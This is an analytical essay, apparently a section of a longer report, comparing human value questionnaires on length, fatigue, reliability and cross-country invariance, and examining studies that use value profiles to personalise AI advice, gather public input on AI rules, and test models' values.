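Lengthening the questionnaire from 20 items to 80 adds about 15 minutes per user and corrects the order of two values for roughly one user in ten. Most of those users hold the two values almost equally, so the wrong order would have done them relatively little harm. If a user values benevolence far more than achievement, two items for each will usually show it. The longer questionnaire is hard to justify for an assistant that suggests weekend plans, but it might be worth the time before an assistant advises someone on medical treatment or a change of career.

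The formula also assumes that people answer the eightieth item as carefully as the first. If they get tired, the extra questions will improve accuracy less than the table suggests.

### Minutes and mental difficulty

A task can be long but easy, or short but hard, so the time it takes is only part of the burden. The available figures on time are rough:

| Instrument | What respondents do | Time |
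|---|---|---|
| RVS | Put two lists of 18 values in order | About three times as long as a similar rating task |
| SVS | Rate 56 or 57 values, after choosing the extremes of each list | About 12 minutes longer than a best-worst survey with 11 sets |
| Best-worst scaling, 20 values | Make 42 choices from 21 sets of five | One of several survey modules lasting 5 to 10 minutes each |
| PVQ with 21 items | Judge 21 portraits of two sentences | 5 to 6 minutes |
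| PVQ with 57 items | Judge 57 portraits of one sentence | 14 to 16 minutes at the same pace, and probably less |

The estimate for ranking comes from Munson and McIntyre (1979), cited in *The Measurement of Values for Children*. They also concluded that ratings save this time with little loss of accuracy. *The Measurement of Values for Children* lists mental effort as a separate drawback of ranking, which takes concentration and "considerable cognitive sophistication". People ranking a list have to keep returning to the values they have already placed, whereas people rating it can forget each value after answering. Any gain in precision may depend on how much effort people are willing to make.

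Best-worst scaling splits this work into 21 comparisons of only five values each, which may bore people more than it confuses them. The method doesn't seem to put people off more than rating does. In Lake and colleagues' study, 45 per cent of those who completed the first best-worst survey completed it again a year later, compared with 40 per cent for the personality ratings. Both groups came from the same consumer panel, and the researchers suspect that most of the loss was ordinary panel turnover.

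The SVS is hard mainly because its terms are abstract, and *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) also describes it as demanding in time and effort. The PVQ requires more reading per answer, but Schwartz reports that respondents treat it as a simple task and rarely ask questions about it.

Rokeach and Schwartz both added short explanations to their values to clarify the abstract terms. But when Hollen added defining phrases to Rokeach's lists, the students' rankings became less stable. A phrase can narrow a value to something the respondent cares about less, or give them one more thing to weigh. Hollen's students were used to abstract words, so explanations might still help people with little schooling.

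### Who has difficulty

Schooling and age both affect which instrument people can use. The PVQ had worked better than the SVS in South Africa, and a survey there of more than 3,000 people in eight languages also gives some evidence that people understood the portraits. Those with more education gave more weight to self-direction (a correlation of .17) and less to conformity (−.18), as Schwartz had predicted. Random answers would not have produced this pattern. However, the correlations are small and can't show how well any one person understood the questions.

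Even 11-year-olds understood the portraits in Schwartz's tests, and the Chinese study suggests that age makes only a modest difference to how consistently people answer. The average alpha for the 19 values was .65 at ages 11 to 13, .66 among people in their twenties and .73 among those in their forties. The children completed the questionnaire on paper in class, with a teacher present, and might have been less careful at home on a phone.

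Respondents who understand a question may still not want to put effort into answering it. Krosnick and Alwin call this satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an acceptable solution instead of looking for the best one. They expect more of it when a question is hard, when respondents find the thinking it requires difficult, and towards the end of an interview. On a rating scale, the easiest way to do this is to pick a reasonable answer and repeat it.

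In the 1980 General Social Survey, about a fifth of the people who rated Kohn's 13 qualities gave the same score to at least 11 of them. More educated people varied their ratings more (a correlation of .25) and gave slightly lower ratings on average (−.16). But education accounts for only about 6 per cent of the differences in how much people varied their ratings, so a developer can't solve the problem of near-identical ratings by giving less educated users a different questionnaire.

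Few people give the same answer to most items throughout a survey. Smallenbroek and colleagues gave 1,030 Germans three value questionnaires online and looked for people who had given the same answer to at least three-quarters of the items on all three. They removed only three people.

Answers given with little effort can also make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Krosnick and Alwin describe an earlier experiment in which Americans said whether Russian leaders wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations wanted peace with Israel. The two answers were strongly related. The relationship disappeared when interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion on each question and the researchers left out those who did not. Such correlations raise alpha. Suppose two items for a value correlate at .30, which gives an alpha of .46. If a habit of choosing high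 or low numbers adds 50% to the variance of both answers, the correlation rises to .53 and alpha to .70, although the items measure the value no better than before. Anyone who lengthens a questionnaire should therefore check whether people start repeating the same answer, because a rise in alpha may come from fatigue.

### Asking fewer questions

Researchers who can't ask respondents for 20 minutes often combine neighbouring values into broad scores. The 21-item PVQ gives four broad scores with four to six items each, and their alphas in the six countries ranged from .68 to .76. The 57-item version has nine to 18 items for each broad value, and its alphas in China ranged from .83 to .90. Broad scores are well suited to dilemmas between values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

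Broad scores can hide important differences, though. In South Africa, people with more education gave less weight to conformity and tradition but more to security (a correlation of .11). A single conservation score would combine these opposite tendencies. An assistant given only a user's high conservation score could not tell whether the user wanted a safe neighbourhood or obedient children.

Another option is to keep the separate values and ask fewer questions about each. *When cultures clash*, a study of attitudes to migrants in the Netherlands, used two portraits instead of three for each of 16 values to limit fatigue. Participants described the values of Dutch people and then those of a migrant group, so this cut the questionnaire from 96 items to 64. By the Spearman–Brown formula, removing one item from a three-item scale with a reliability of .70 lowers the reliability to .61. The loss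 may have been smaller here, because the researchers kept the items most closely tied to each value.

*Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* used the 21-item PVQ and merged tradition with conformity, which left nine scores with alphas from .60 to .74. The merged score had the lowest alpha, so combining two values does not always fix low reliability. The researchers had not expected high alphas from so few items covering such broad values.

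Smallenbroek and colleagues went further with a ten-item version of the SVS, with one item for each value. They combined the items into four broad scores, partly because single answers contain so much error. The short version suits their purpose of tracking how Germans' values changed over 18 years. It would suit an assistant less well, since a user who misread one word could end up with the wrong priority.

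A developer could also use adaptive questioning, in which earlier answers determine which questions come next. Every user might start with two items for each of the ten values. If a decision later set benevolence against achievement and the user's scores for them were close, the assistant could ask six more questions about each. That would add 12 questions and take about three minutes, whereas asking six more about all ten values would add 60 questions and take about a quarter of an hour. Users whose scores were already far apart would get no extra questions. Hollen's results suggest that more questions would help most in the middle of a person's list.

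Adaptive questioning also has drawbacks. Researchers can't compare people who answered different items by averaging their answers, because some portraits are easier to agree with than others. They would first need data from many people to work out how people tend to respond to each item. A user who is asked several questions about helping friends just before a decision about a friend may also guess their purpose and answer with that decision in mind. Spreading a fixed questionnaire over several short sessions avoids both problems, and Lake and colleagues divided their surveys this way to reduce fatigue. But users wait longer for a complete profile.

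### Whether scores mean the same in different groups

Even a very reliable score can mean different things in different countries. Suppose translators make the portrait for tradition sound milder in one language than in another. People who read the milder version will agree with it more readily, even if they care about tradition no more than the others do. Adding items won't correct this if they all have the same fault.

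Psychologists test for the problem by checking measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each group. They usually treat a person's answer to an item as *τ* + *λη* + *e*. Here *η* is how strongly the person holds the value, *λ* is how much the answer rises with it, *τ* is the item's starting level and *e* is random error. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* sets out three levels, each stricter than the one before:

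| Level | What must match across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which value | Whether the values have the same basic structure |
| Metric | Also *λ* for each item | How strongly a value is related to other things |
| Scalar | Also *τ* for each item | Average scores |

If *λ* is 1 in both countries and people in both hold a value at an average strength of 4, but *τ* is 0 in one country and 0.5 in the other, the average answers will be 4 and 4.5. A researcher who assumed scalar invariance would report a difference in values that doesn't exist.

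In studies using the European Social Survey, the 21-item PVQ reached metric but not scalar invariance, even after researchers merged the values into seven. They could compare how closely tradition is related to religious observance in Poland and Sweden, but they had no sound basis for saying that Poles value tradition more than Swedes do.

Longer versions do better in some comparisons. Cieciuch and Davidov compared the 21-item and 40-item versions in Poland and Germany, and the longer one reached scalar invariance for every value except stimulation. Many researchers accept partial invariance, in which at least two items for a value work the same way in every group. This standard is also harder for short scales to meet, because a value with only two items needs both to match, while a value with four can have two that don't.

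Researchers who tested an early form of the 57-item version in eight countries found exact scalar invariance for ten of the 19 values. They then tested the same data with a method that allows small differences between countries, and all 19 values passed. Simulations suggest that differences this small do not distort conclusions. But each country's sample had only 201 to 547 people, and the researchers call for tests with data from whole populations.

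Adding countries makes the test harder to pass. In *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026) reviewed 233 publications and found that the 40-item PVQ had reached only partial metric invariance across 14 countries. The 21-item version had reached partial scalar invariance for three of the four broad values across China, Germany and Russia, and they recommended it for measuring values. They found no evidence either way for the SVS. They warn against drawing conclusions from differences between cultures' average scores on nearly all personality measures, including measures of values.

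Partial scalar invariance allows some comparisons between countries if researchers estimate each country's average with a statistical model that relies on the matching items. A simple average of all the answers still includes the faulty items. These faults matter because real differences between countries are small. In a 19-country study that Sheppard and colleagues cite, country accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation in PVQ answers, so a typical country's average was only about a fifth of a standard deviation from the overall average. A slightly milder translation could easily produce a gap of that size. A developer who used raw averages to set an assistant's default priorities for each country could therefore treat users differently because of a translator's wording.

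## What the choice of instrument changes in an AI's behaviour

A value profile has no effect on an AI until a developer decides how to turn the scores into advice, and different rules can turn the same answers into opposite advice. Suppose a user rates benevolence 6, self-direction 5.8 and security 3. She is choosing between moving home to care for a sick parent (option A), which serves benevolence, and keeping a steady job where she makes her own decisions (option B), which serves self-direction and security. A simple program adds up the scores of the values that each option serves:

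| Scoring | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Option A | Option B | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 6 | 5.8 | 3 | 6 | 8.8 | B |
| Centred scores | 1.07 | 0.87 | −1.93 | 1.07 | −1.07 | A |
| Rank points | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Tie |

The instrument limits which of these rules a developer can use. The SVS and the PVQ allow all three, but the RVS gives only ranks. Best-worst scores add up to zero, so they behave much like centred scores.

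Adding raw ratings assumes that zero means no importance, so an option gains points for every extra value it serves, however little the user cares about it. But the lowest PVQ answer scores 1, and nobody has shown where "no importance" falls on the scale. If a developer subtracts *c* from every rating, option A scores 6 − *c* and option B scores 8.8 − 2*c*, so B wins only if *c* is below 2.8. The advice therefore depends on whether the developer treats a PVQ score of 3, "a little like me", as a weak reason to seek security or as no reason.

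Centring sets *c* at the user's own average, here 4.93. Security then has a negative score, so the program counts the job's steadiness against option B, although the user never said she wanted less security. Her average also depends on values that have nothing to do with the decision. If the questionnaire had covered four more values and she had rated each 1, her average would have been 2.69, and centring would have favoured B by 3.43 to 3.31.

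Rank points are equally spaced, so the gap of 0.2 between benevolence and self-direction counts as much as the gap of 2.8 between self-direction and security. The tie also depends on how the ranks are numbered, since points of 2, 1 and 0 would favour A and points of 4, 3 and 2 would favour B.

All three rules agree when each option serves a single value, because they all put benevolence above self-direction. When options serve several values, a developer needs weights that show how much of one value the user would give up for a given amount of another, and an estimate of how far each option would serve each value. The standard questionnaires don't measure these amounts. A developer could instead show the user several pairs of complete options and estimate the weights from her choices, or have the assistant describe the conflict and leave the decision to her.

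### Fitting advice to one user's profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, built an advice system that uses centred PVQ scores to decide what to emphasise. From the 57-item PVQ answers of a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans, they selected 152 profiles, eight for each of the 19 values, that differed as much as possible. Language models then wrote and checked 1,501 dilemmas in which two values from different broad groups conflict. Such conflicts also appeared in a quarter of the requests for personal advice in a sample of 10,000 opening messages to chatbots.

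The system handles each dilemma in four steps:

1. A language model scores each value 0, 0.5 or 1 for its relevance to the dilemma.
2. The program multiplies this relevance by the user's centred score for the value.
3. It selects the two values with the highest results as targets, and up to two relevant values that the user rates below average as low priorities.
4. The model that writes the advice receives both lists, with definitions, and an instruction to put the targets first.

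For the user with the sick parent, the targets would be benevolence and self-direction, and security would be a low priority. The two targets support opposite options, so the model would still have to choose between them, with no information about how close the two scores were.

Multiplying centred scores by relevance also goes wrong when few of the relevant values score above the user's average. Suppose one value is central to the dilemma and has a centred score of −0.8, while another is half as relevant and has a score of −1. The products are −0.8 and −0.5, so the program ranks the second value higher, even though it is less important to the user and less relevant to the dilemma.

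Poole and Jahanbakhsh combined the prompt with two stronger methods. The first, activation steering, adds a pattern associated with a value to the model's internal activity while it writes. The second trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each value, using pairs of replies in which only one reply expresses that value. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and produced 20,064 replies for each method (152 profiles times 132 dilemmas). A second language model rated how strongly each reply expressed each value, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the user's scores for the relevant values. Another model judged the quality of the reasoning.

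| What shaped the advice | Correlation with the user's profile | Quality of reasoning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | .13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | .13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values, grouped by priority | .29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | .37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | .48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and adapters | .52 | 3.41 |

Demographic facts were no substitute for a questionnaire. *Value Portrait* suggests one reason, which is that a model can exaggerate the differences between groups. When researchers told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer as a left-wing or a right-wing person, its answers differed by 0.74 points on hedonism. The difference between left-wing and right-wing respondents to the European Social Survey was 0.03 points.

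The low-priority values had a surprisingly large effect. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed them from the prompt, the correlation fell from .36 to .30, about the same as with the full profile. Because the PVQ doesn't distinguish indifference from rejection, these values can include some that a user rejects and others that the user merely cares little about.

The system worked better for some users than others. With adapters, the average correlation ranged from .41 to .61 depending on which value the user put first, and it tended to be lowest for those who prioritised values such as power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's training had already made its responses cautious and considerate, which conflicted with giving advice that favoured personal success. A more accurate questionnaire would not remove this difference.

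People noticed less of a change than the correlations suggest. Fifty-one participants used a six-point scale to rate how strongly replies expressed particular values. The target values averaged 4.62 in replies written with the selected values and 4.44 in replies written without information about the user. Participants did not rate the values in replies produced with steering or adapters, so the evidence on the values in those replies comes only from automatic ratings. Another 52 people judged the reasoning and marked the adapters down less than the automatic judge did (3.88 against 3.41).

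Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested whether advice matched a questionnaire profile. They deliberately did not ask users whether the advice was good, because people may like a reply for other reasons. Since every profile came from the PVQ, the results can't show whether rankings or best-worst choices would have worked better. A different instrument would usually change the prompt only if it changed which relevant values came out at the top or bottom.

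The researchers also warn that advice fitted to someone's values is probably more persuasive. A company could use the same value profile to sell something or influence a vote. They argue that developers should collect profiles only with consent that users can withdraw, and should tell users when a reply is tailored to their values.

### Whether people choose the advisor that matches their values

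A program can match a user's profile and still give advice that the user doesn't want. Park and colleagues tested this by separating the decision an advisor recommends from the reasons it gives. Take a participant who scored higher on benevolence than on achievement and was considering the friend's birthday party. The three advisors replied as follows:

| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
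| Matches the decision and the reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows care for a friend |
| Matches only the decision | Go to the party | Handling a full schedule builds a reputation for competence |
| Matches only the reasons | Stay home and work | An exhausted guest can't be warm or attentive |

After each dilemma, participants said which advisor they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. They chose the one that matched only their reasons 40 per cent of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31 per cent, and the one that matched only their decision 29 per cent.

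The researchers suggest that people may want to hear an alternative if it appeals to values they share. Another possibility is that the questionnaire had not identified the option people wanted. Of the 121 participants, 107 (88 per cent) put self-transcendence above self-enhancement, although not necessarily above every other value. In dilemmas between these two groups of values, the reasons-only advisor therefore usually offered an unselfish reason for the self-interested option, such as taking a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics in order to improve it from within. Some participants may have welcomed the excuse. Consistent with this, participants preferred this advisor more strongly in these dilemmas than in those about openness and conservation. Because participants chose between advisors rather than options, the study can't separate the two explanations.

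Errors in the questionnaire would also shrink the measured differences between advisors. Suppose a participant puts achievement first, but the PVQ gives benevolence the higher score. The advisor meant to match both the decision and the reasons would then match neither, and the other two would swap roles. If this happened in a quarter of cases, the measured gap between the reasons-only and decision-only advisors would be about half the real gap.

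When participants considered using the advisors for new tasks, the reasons-only advisor lost its lead and no advisor was reliably ahead. Participants refused all the advisors in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, 27 per cent about who should draft a message and 38 per cent about who should act for them. The tasks were hypothetical and the drafting questions used different situations, but the questions about consulting and acting used the same six. The difference between 12 and 38 per cent is therefore good evidence that people who would take an AI's advice often don't want it to act for them.

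Participants also refused more often when their scores for the competing values were far apart. The third with the largest gaps refused in 41 per cent of drafting choices, compared with 16 per cent for the third with the smallest. Developers can more easily predict which value people with large gaps will favour, but these people may be the least willing to let an AI write for them.

Both studies used dilemmas between values that the researchers had chosen because they contrast. Park and colleagues started with 200 everyday dilemmas and had two language models identify the values involved. One model placed the two sides at opposite poles of Schwartz's circle in only 57 dilemmas, and the other did so in only 49. Most of the remaining dilemmas set closer values against each other, most often benevolence against security. Advisors built from value profiles may do worse in such dilemmas, because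 one action can more easily serve both values and the questionnaire separates them less clearly.

### Linking a profile to the replies people agree with

Researchers can learn which values a reply fits by asking people with different value profiles what they think of it, rather than deciding in advance. *Value Portrait* did this with 104 real questions, taken from chatbot conversations, an advice column and an online forum. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question, 520 in all. Each of 681 participants read some of the replies and rated how similar each one was to their own thoughts, using the PVQ's six answer options. They also completed the 21-item PVQ.

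The researchers then correlated participants' judgements of each reply with their value scores. For example, they linked a reply to security if people who scored high on security tended to agree with it and people who scored low tended to disagree. They kept only statistically significant links with a correlation above .3 or below -.3.

This method showed that a reply written to express a value often fails to appeal to the people who hold it. The researchers first had GPT-4o write each reply to express a particular value, but only 11 per cent of the replies were linked to the intended value. They also tested samples from two existing collections of texts that people or language models had labelled with values. Only 5 per cent of the items from one and 10 per cent from the other were linked to the value on their label. These results cast some doubt on Poole and Jahanbakhsh's measure, which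 relies on a language model to identify which values a reply expresses. The model may classify advice as expressing benevolence even if benevolent people don't agree with it.

But many of the links in *Value Portrait* may be accidental. An average of 46 people judged each reply, and with that many judges, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than .3 about 4 per cent of the time. *Value Portrait* tested 5,200 pairs of a reply and a value, so we should expect about 220 accidental links if most replies have no real connection to most values. It found 549 links, so as many as two in five could be accidental.

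The choice of instrument matters because unreliable value scores can hide real links. If a value's score has a reliability of .50, a real correlation of .42 will appear as only .30. A longer questionnaire would help the researchers find more of the real links, but they would need more participants for each reply to reduce the number of chance links.

### One AI for everyone

A developer who wants one set of rules for a whole population can worry less about the instrument, because different methods put a group's values in nearly the same order even when their results for individuals differ. The larger problem is that an average order can't fit everyone. In Park and colleagues' sample, an assistant that always favoured self-transcendence over self-enhancement would have matched the priorities of 88 per cent of people, but one that always favoured conservation over openness to change would have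 gone against the priorities of 35 per cent.

AI companies that have consulted the public have mostly asked about the AI's behaviour rather than people's own values. In *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes an exercise it ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative of the population, received the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!". They could vote on proposed rules or add their own on Polis, an online platform for large group discussions.

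Anthropic turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with the company's existing one, and the public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on the company's own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias and did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

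Voting on rules one at a time has the same weakness as rating values one at a time. People can approve both "be honest" and "be kind" without saying what a chatbot should do when the truth would hurt. If 92 per cent approve the first rule and 88 per cent the second, slightly more people accept honesty as a rule, but most might still put kindness first when the two conflict.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) instead asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank different replies to the same prompts. OpenAI then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which it describes as an evolving document of background values and explicit rules for its models. People largely agreed with the document, and the company adopted some changes where they did not. Anthropic's exercise used the public's votes to produce a separate constitution for an experimental model rather than to amend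 existing rules.

Ranking replies makes people choose between, for example, a blunt answer and a tactful one, so it shows more about trade-offs than voting on rules does. But rankings are harder to interpret, because people can prefer a reply for being kinder, shorter or more accurate, and the developer has to work out which. A company could use both methods by asking people to vote on rules and then rank replies to cases in which two popular rules conflict.

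### Checking what the model actually does

A developer who has trained or instructed a model to follow certain values can easily check the result by giving the model the questionnaire that people completed. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* that this check can be misleading. They gave eight open-weight models the 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ, and also calculated how likely each model was to produce the replies that *Value Portrait* had linked to each value.

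The two questionnaires ranked a model's values in similar orders, with an average correlation of .74. Their rankings matched the one based on the model's replies much less closely, with correlations of .31 for the longer version and .28 for the shorter. The match also varied greatly between models, from .72 to −.08 for the longer version.

Song and colleagues think the questionnaires make it too obvious what they measure. They showed models one item at a time and asked whether it measured a particular value. On an index where 1 is perfect, the models scored about .7 for PVQ items and .1 for the realistic replies. A model can therefore give matching answers to every item about benevolence because the wording makes the subject obvious, even if benevolence has no consistent influence on its advice. People can also tell what the PVQ is about, but researchers have at least related people's scores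 to their behaviour.

The researchers' measure of behaviour also has problems. It averages the probabilities of whole replies, and a long reply is usually less probable than a short one whatever values it expresses. Song and colleagues also describe selecting replies by the strength of their link to a value, whether positive or negative. If they did this, they mixed replies that benevolent people agreed with and replies they rejected. Some of the low agreement may come from these choices rather than from the models. The results are still a good reason not to treat a model's questionnaire answers as proof that value training has worked.

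Instructions can also have unintended effects. In one *Value Portrait* test, researchers told GPT-4o to prioritise benevolence. Its benevolence score rose by only 0.11 points, while its security score rose by 1.08. A developer who checked only benevolence would have missed the larger change.

Forcing a model to rank values prevents it from approving of everything. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-sort, in which people sort statements into columns from lowest to highest priority, with a fixed number of places in each column. Thirty-five people sorted 140 statements about moral values into nine columns, with eight places in each end column and 28 in the middle. Twelve language models ranked all 140 statements, and a program divided each ranking into the same columns. Each model ranked the statements 20 times, 10 of them at a setting that allows more random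 variation.

The people's sorts fell into three broad viewpoints, which the researchers called empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. They then tested whether the models organised the statements similarly. On one measure, where 1 is a perfect match, the highest score for any model was .18.

Models that gave consistent answers were not necessarily closer to people. At the less random setting, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced almost the same ranking every time (an average correlation of .997), but its match with the human structure was −.03. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was much less consistent (.48) and matched slightly better (.11).

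This result comes partly from how the researchers calculated the match. They inferred each model's value structure from the differences between its repeated rankings. Two Alibaba models gave the same ranking every time, so the researchers couldn't do the calculation for them, even though their priorities were clear. For the other models, the score partly reflects how closely their random variation resembles differences between people. A simpler comparison between each model's average ranking and the closest human viewpoint gave a median correlation of .14 and a maximum of .33.

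Even a forced ranking depends heavily on the wording of the request. When the researchers rephrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its old and new average rankings was only .10 at one setting and .30 at the other. A developer who ran the test once could mistake an effect of the wording for the model's priorities.

A more direct check would compare an AI's advice with users' own decisions. Each user could complete the PVQ, a ranking and a best-worst survey, then choose between the options in 20 dilemmas. The developer would build one advisor from each instrument and count how often it recommended the option the user had chosen. Users would also rate the advice without knowing which instrument it came from. None of the studies described here has made this comparison, so the claim that one instrument produces better-aligned AI than another remains untested.

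### A person's goals are not instructions for an assistant

A deeper objection is that the questionnaires measure what people want from their own lives, while a developer needs to know how people want an AI to behave. Someone who values power doesn't necessarily want an assistant that seeks power, and someone who values obedience in children may want software that questions a bad instruction.

*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) found that people don't simply want an AI to copy their own goals. The study adapted Schwartz's 56 values to questions about AI and surveyed 112 people in seven countries about its use in writing, education, healthcare and public services. In their comments, participants described values such as ambition, wealth and enjoying life as irrelevant to AI. Many said that AI should be neutral and subordinate to people, and should not act on its own. The priorities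 they mentioned most often were fairness (27 people), trustworthiness (19) and accuracy (10). The survey can't reliably compare countries because it had only four people for each combination of country and use.

Supporters of value profiles can reply that an assistant doesn't have to adopt a user's goals to serve them. A financial adviser can help an ambitious client without being ambitious. On this view, a high score for achievement is information about the client, and the adviser's honesty and caution come from separate rules. This answers much of the objection, but developers still have to keep the user's values separate from the rules for the assistant's own conduct. Poole and Jahanbakhsh instructed the model that its output "should embody and be consistent with these values". For a user who puts power first, that could mean helping her gain influence or writing in a domineering way.

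A profile also doesn't show how the assistant should treat the user. Two people might both score 6 for independence of thought on the PVQ, but one might want an assistant that sets out the options without recommending one, while the other might want one that argues with her so she can test her own view. A developer would have to ask them separately about recommendations, disagreement and permission to act.

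Those extra questions would have the same format problem, because most users would probably rate fairness, honesty, accuracy and privacy all as very important. To find out which they would prioritise, a developer would have to ask about a specific conflict, such as whether an assistant should read a user's private messages to give a more accurate answer.
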